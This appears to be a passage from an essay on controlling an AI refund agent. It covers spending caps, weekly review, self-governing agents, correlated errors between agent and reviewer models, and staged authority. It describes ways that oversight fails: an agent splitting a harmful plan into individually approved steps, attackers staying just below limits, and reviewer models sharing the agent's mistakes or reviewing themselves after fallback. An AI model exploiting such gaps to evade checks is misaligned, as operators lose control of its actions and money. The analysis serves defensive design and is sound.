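Many permitted refunds can add up to a serious loss if the weekly review misses them. The $3,500 limit assumes that the owner recognises bad refunds and stops them. If the owner approves each week's list of plausible amounts at a glance, the agent could lose $500 a day for a year, or $182,500. Attackers may learn where the limits are and stay just below them, as Marín and Chaudhary warn. A fraudster could claim $49 through each of several accounts, and a per-customer cap would not catch this unless the shop realised that one person controlled them all.

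Salfeld-Nebgen's hub has the same weakness, because an agent can divide a harmful plan into steps that each have the right evidence. The paper recommends human review of new or unusual patterns.

Some decisions also require judgment that fixed rules cannot supply. Suppose a customer sends a photograph of a broken vase and says it arrived that way. The shop can confirm the purchase from its order database and the delivery from the courier's records, but neither record would show when the vase broke. The shop could add a service to assess the photograph, but that service would probably use a model, so the decision would still depend on one.

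### The case for governance inside the agent

For decisions like this, there is a good argument for teaching the agent to govern itself. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent under external controls to an employee who obeys only when watched. Employees who understand why a rule exists can apply it in situations its author never imagined. Bandara and colleagues argue that language models can do something similar, because they can interpret written rules and the reasons behind them.

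A customer might ask the shop to send a $45 refund to a friend's card. The amount is below both caps, and external software would approve it because nobody anticipated the request and wrote a rule about whose card can receive a refund. An agent told to "return money only to the card that paid, because fraudsters redirect refunds" has an instruction that covers this request. An agent told only that refunds should return customers to their original financial position might still infer that it should refuse.

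This approach can also be cheap, because the operator can write the rules in ordinary language and does not need signed evidence from other companies. Bandara and colleagues use a separate server to store the rules and the agent's records, and a program that adds the relevant rules to each prompt, but a small shop could probably put its few rules straight into the agent's instruction file. Before acting, the agent states what it intends to do, reads the relevant rules, reasons about whether they allow the action, and then proceeds, revises the plan or asks a person. It records its reasoning each time.

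A test of this approach used a supply-chain agent in four scenarios, each repeated ten times with different wording. The agent made the right decision in 38 of 40 runs, with an average delay of 0.65 seconds per action. One scenario involved a $45,000 order under rules that required human approval for anything over $10,000. The agent referred the order to a person in nine of the ten runs and made the wrong decision in the other.

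With ten runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be between 0.3 and 45 per cent. More importantly, ordinary software can compare $45,000 with $10,000 and get the right answer every time. In both failed runs, the agent retrieved the right rules and identified the conflict but reached the wrong conclusion. A good record of its reasoning therefore did not prevent the mistake.

The experiment provides little evidence that the agent can handle cases its rules do not cover, which is the main advantage claimed for this approach. Bandara and colleagues cite a scenario in which a misleading request directed the agent to an unverified supplier. But one of its rules already required it to contact only verified suppliers, so a simple lookup would have caught the problem. They also did not run an external system on the same tasks, so the results cannot show which approach works better.

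The paper acknowledges that the agent may decide differently from one run to the next, and that a malicious prompt could lead it to justify a forbidden action. It recommends a fixed external control where an operator needs certainty. The shop could reasonably use written reasons to guide the agent's judgement about the vase and a cap to limit the loss if that judgement is poor. The shop would have to test the written reasons again after a change of model.

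### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

The shop might also have a second model review each refund before paying it. If the agent wrongly approves 4 per cent of requests and the reviewer misses 10 per cent of those errors, 4 bad refunds in every 1,000 requests get through. If the reviewer accepts the same false stories as the agent and misses half of the errors, 20 get through. These invented rates show why the shop cannot test the two models separately and multiply their failure rates.

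Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers on two sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. On the other set, answered by 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

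More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. A more accurate reviewer model will make fewer mistakes overall, but it may share a larger proportion of them with the agent.

Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. The effect was especially strong for models from the same provider. An operator would recreate these conditions by running a cheap model as the agent and paying for a stronger one from the same company to review it.

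Choosing a reviewer model from another company helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that, after accounting for other characteristics such as accuracy, models from the same provider agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different providers, by about 2 percentage points in the first set of questions and 7 in the second. Most of the agreement on wrong answers remained between models from different companies.

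*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters would reduce the variance of the error by two thirds if their errors were independent, but by only about 15 per cent if the correlation were 0.77. The paper cites earlier research that gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so the comparison with humans is rough.

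Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted. Correlated errors explain part of this result, but including weaker models can also make a vote less accurate than the best model alone.

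These studies all concern forecasts or answers to questions, and none tested a model that reviews an agent's tool calls. A reviewer with different instructions and access to the order records might catch more mistakes than expected from these figures. The shop could test this by giving the reviewer real mistakes the agent has made and counting how many it stops.

A reviewer from the same provider can also change at the same time as the agent, and fallback can leave both running on the same model. If the agent ran on Claude Fable 5 and the reviewer on Opus 4.8, a flagged request would fall back to Opus 4.8, which would then review its own decision. A reviewer from another company would avoid these problems, though it might still share many of the agent's errors.

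### When limits are too tight to be useful

If an agent can only make small refunds and needs permission for everything else, the shop might do just as well with an online form. This objection is strongest when an operator wants an agent for its judgement. A letting agency might want its agent to arrange an emergency boiler repair at night, but a $50 cap would stop it from doing so if the repair cost $300.

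An agent whose actions are limited can still do most of the preparation. Salfeld-Nebgen and Shajari both let the agent plan and propose actions without restriction. The shop's agent could read a customer's complaint, find the order, examine the photographs and recommend a $180 refund for the owner to approve.

Suppose the shop gets 50 valid refund requests a week, 40 of them for $50 or less, and each takes six minutes to handle by hand, for a total of five hours. If the agent handles the small refunds and prepares the large ones, the owner might spend a minute checking each of the 50. Even with the tight cap, the agent would still save more than four hours a week.

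The owner can also raise the cap without increasing the maximum loss by reviewing more often. A daily cap of $3,500 with a daily review allows the same maximum loss as a daily cap of $500 with a weekly review. For the letting agency, a separate allowance of $400 for one emergency repair a night, payable only to approved contractors, would be more useful than a general cap of $50.

Shajari suggests widening an agent's authority in stages, as an employer might with a new employee. The shop's agent might start by recommending refunds, then issue refunds of up to $20, and later up to $50 or $200. It could not promote itself, and success at one stage would not automatically justify moving to the next. Shajari's experiments tested reducing and restoring authority, but not this gradual expansion.

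A small operator may run out of time to collect the evidence. At 40 refunds a week, the shop would need about 12 weeks to review 500. If all 500 were justified, it could claim an error rate below 0.6 per cent. To claim a rate below 0.1 per cent, it would need 3,000 clean cases, which would take 75 weeks. Several of the model snapshots described earlier lasted only 12 to 16 months, so the provider might retire the model before the review was finished. The shop could then return to the $20 limit while it collected evidence for the replacement.

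If a task requires broad discretion and a single mistake could cost more than the operator can afford, a person should do it, because any safe limit on an agent may also prevent it from doing the job.
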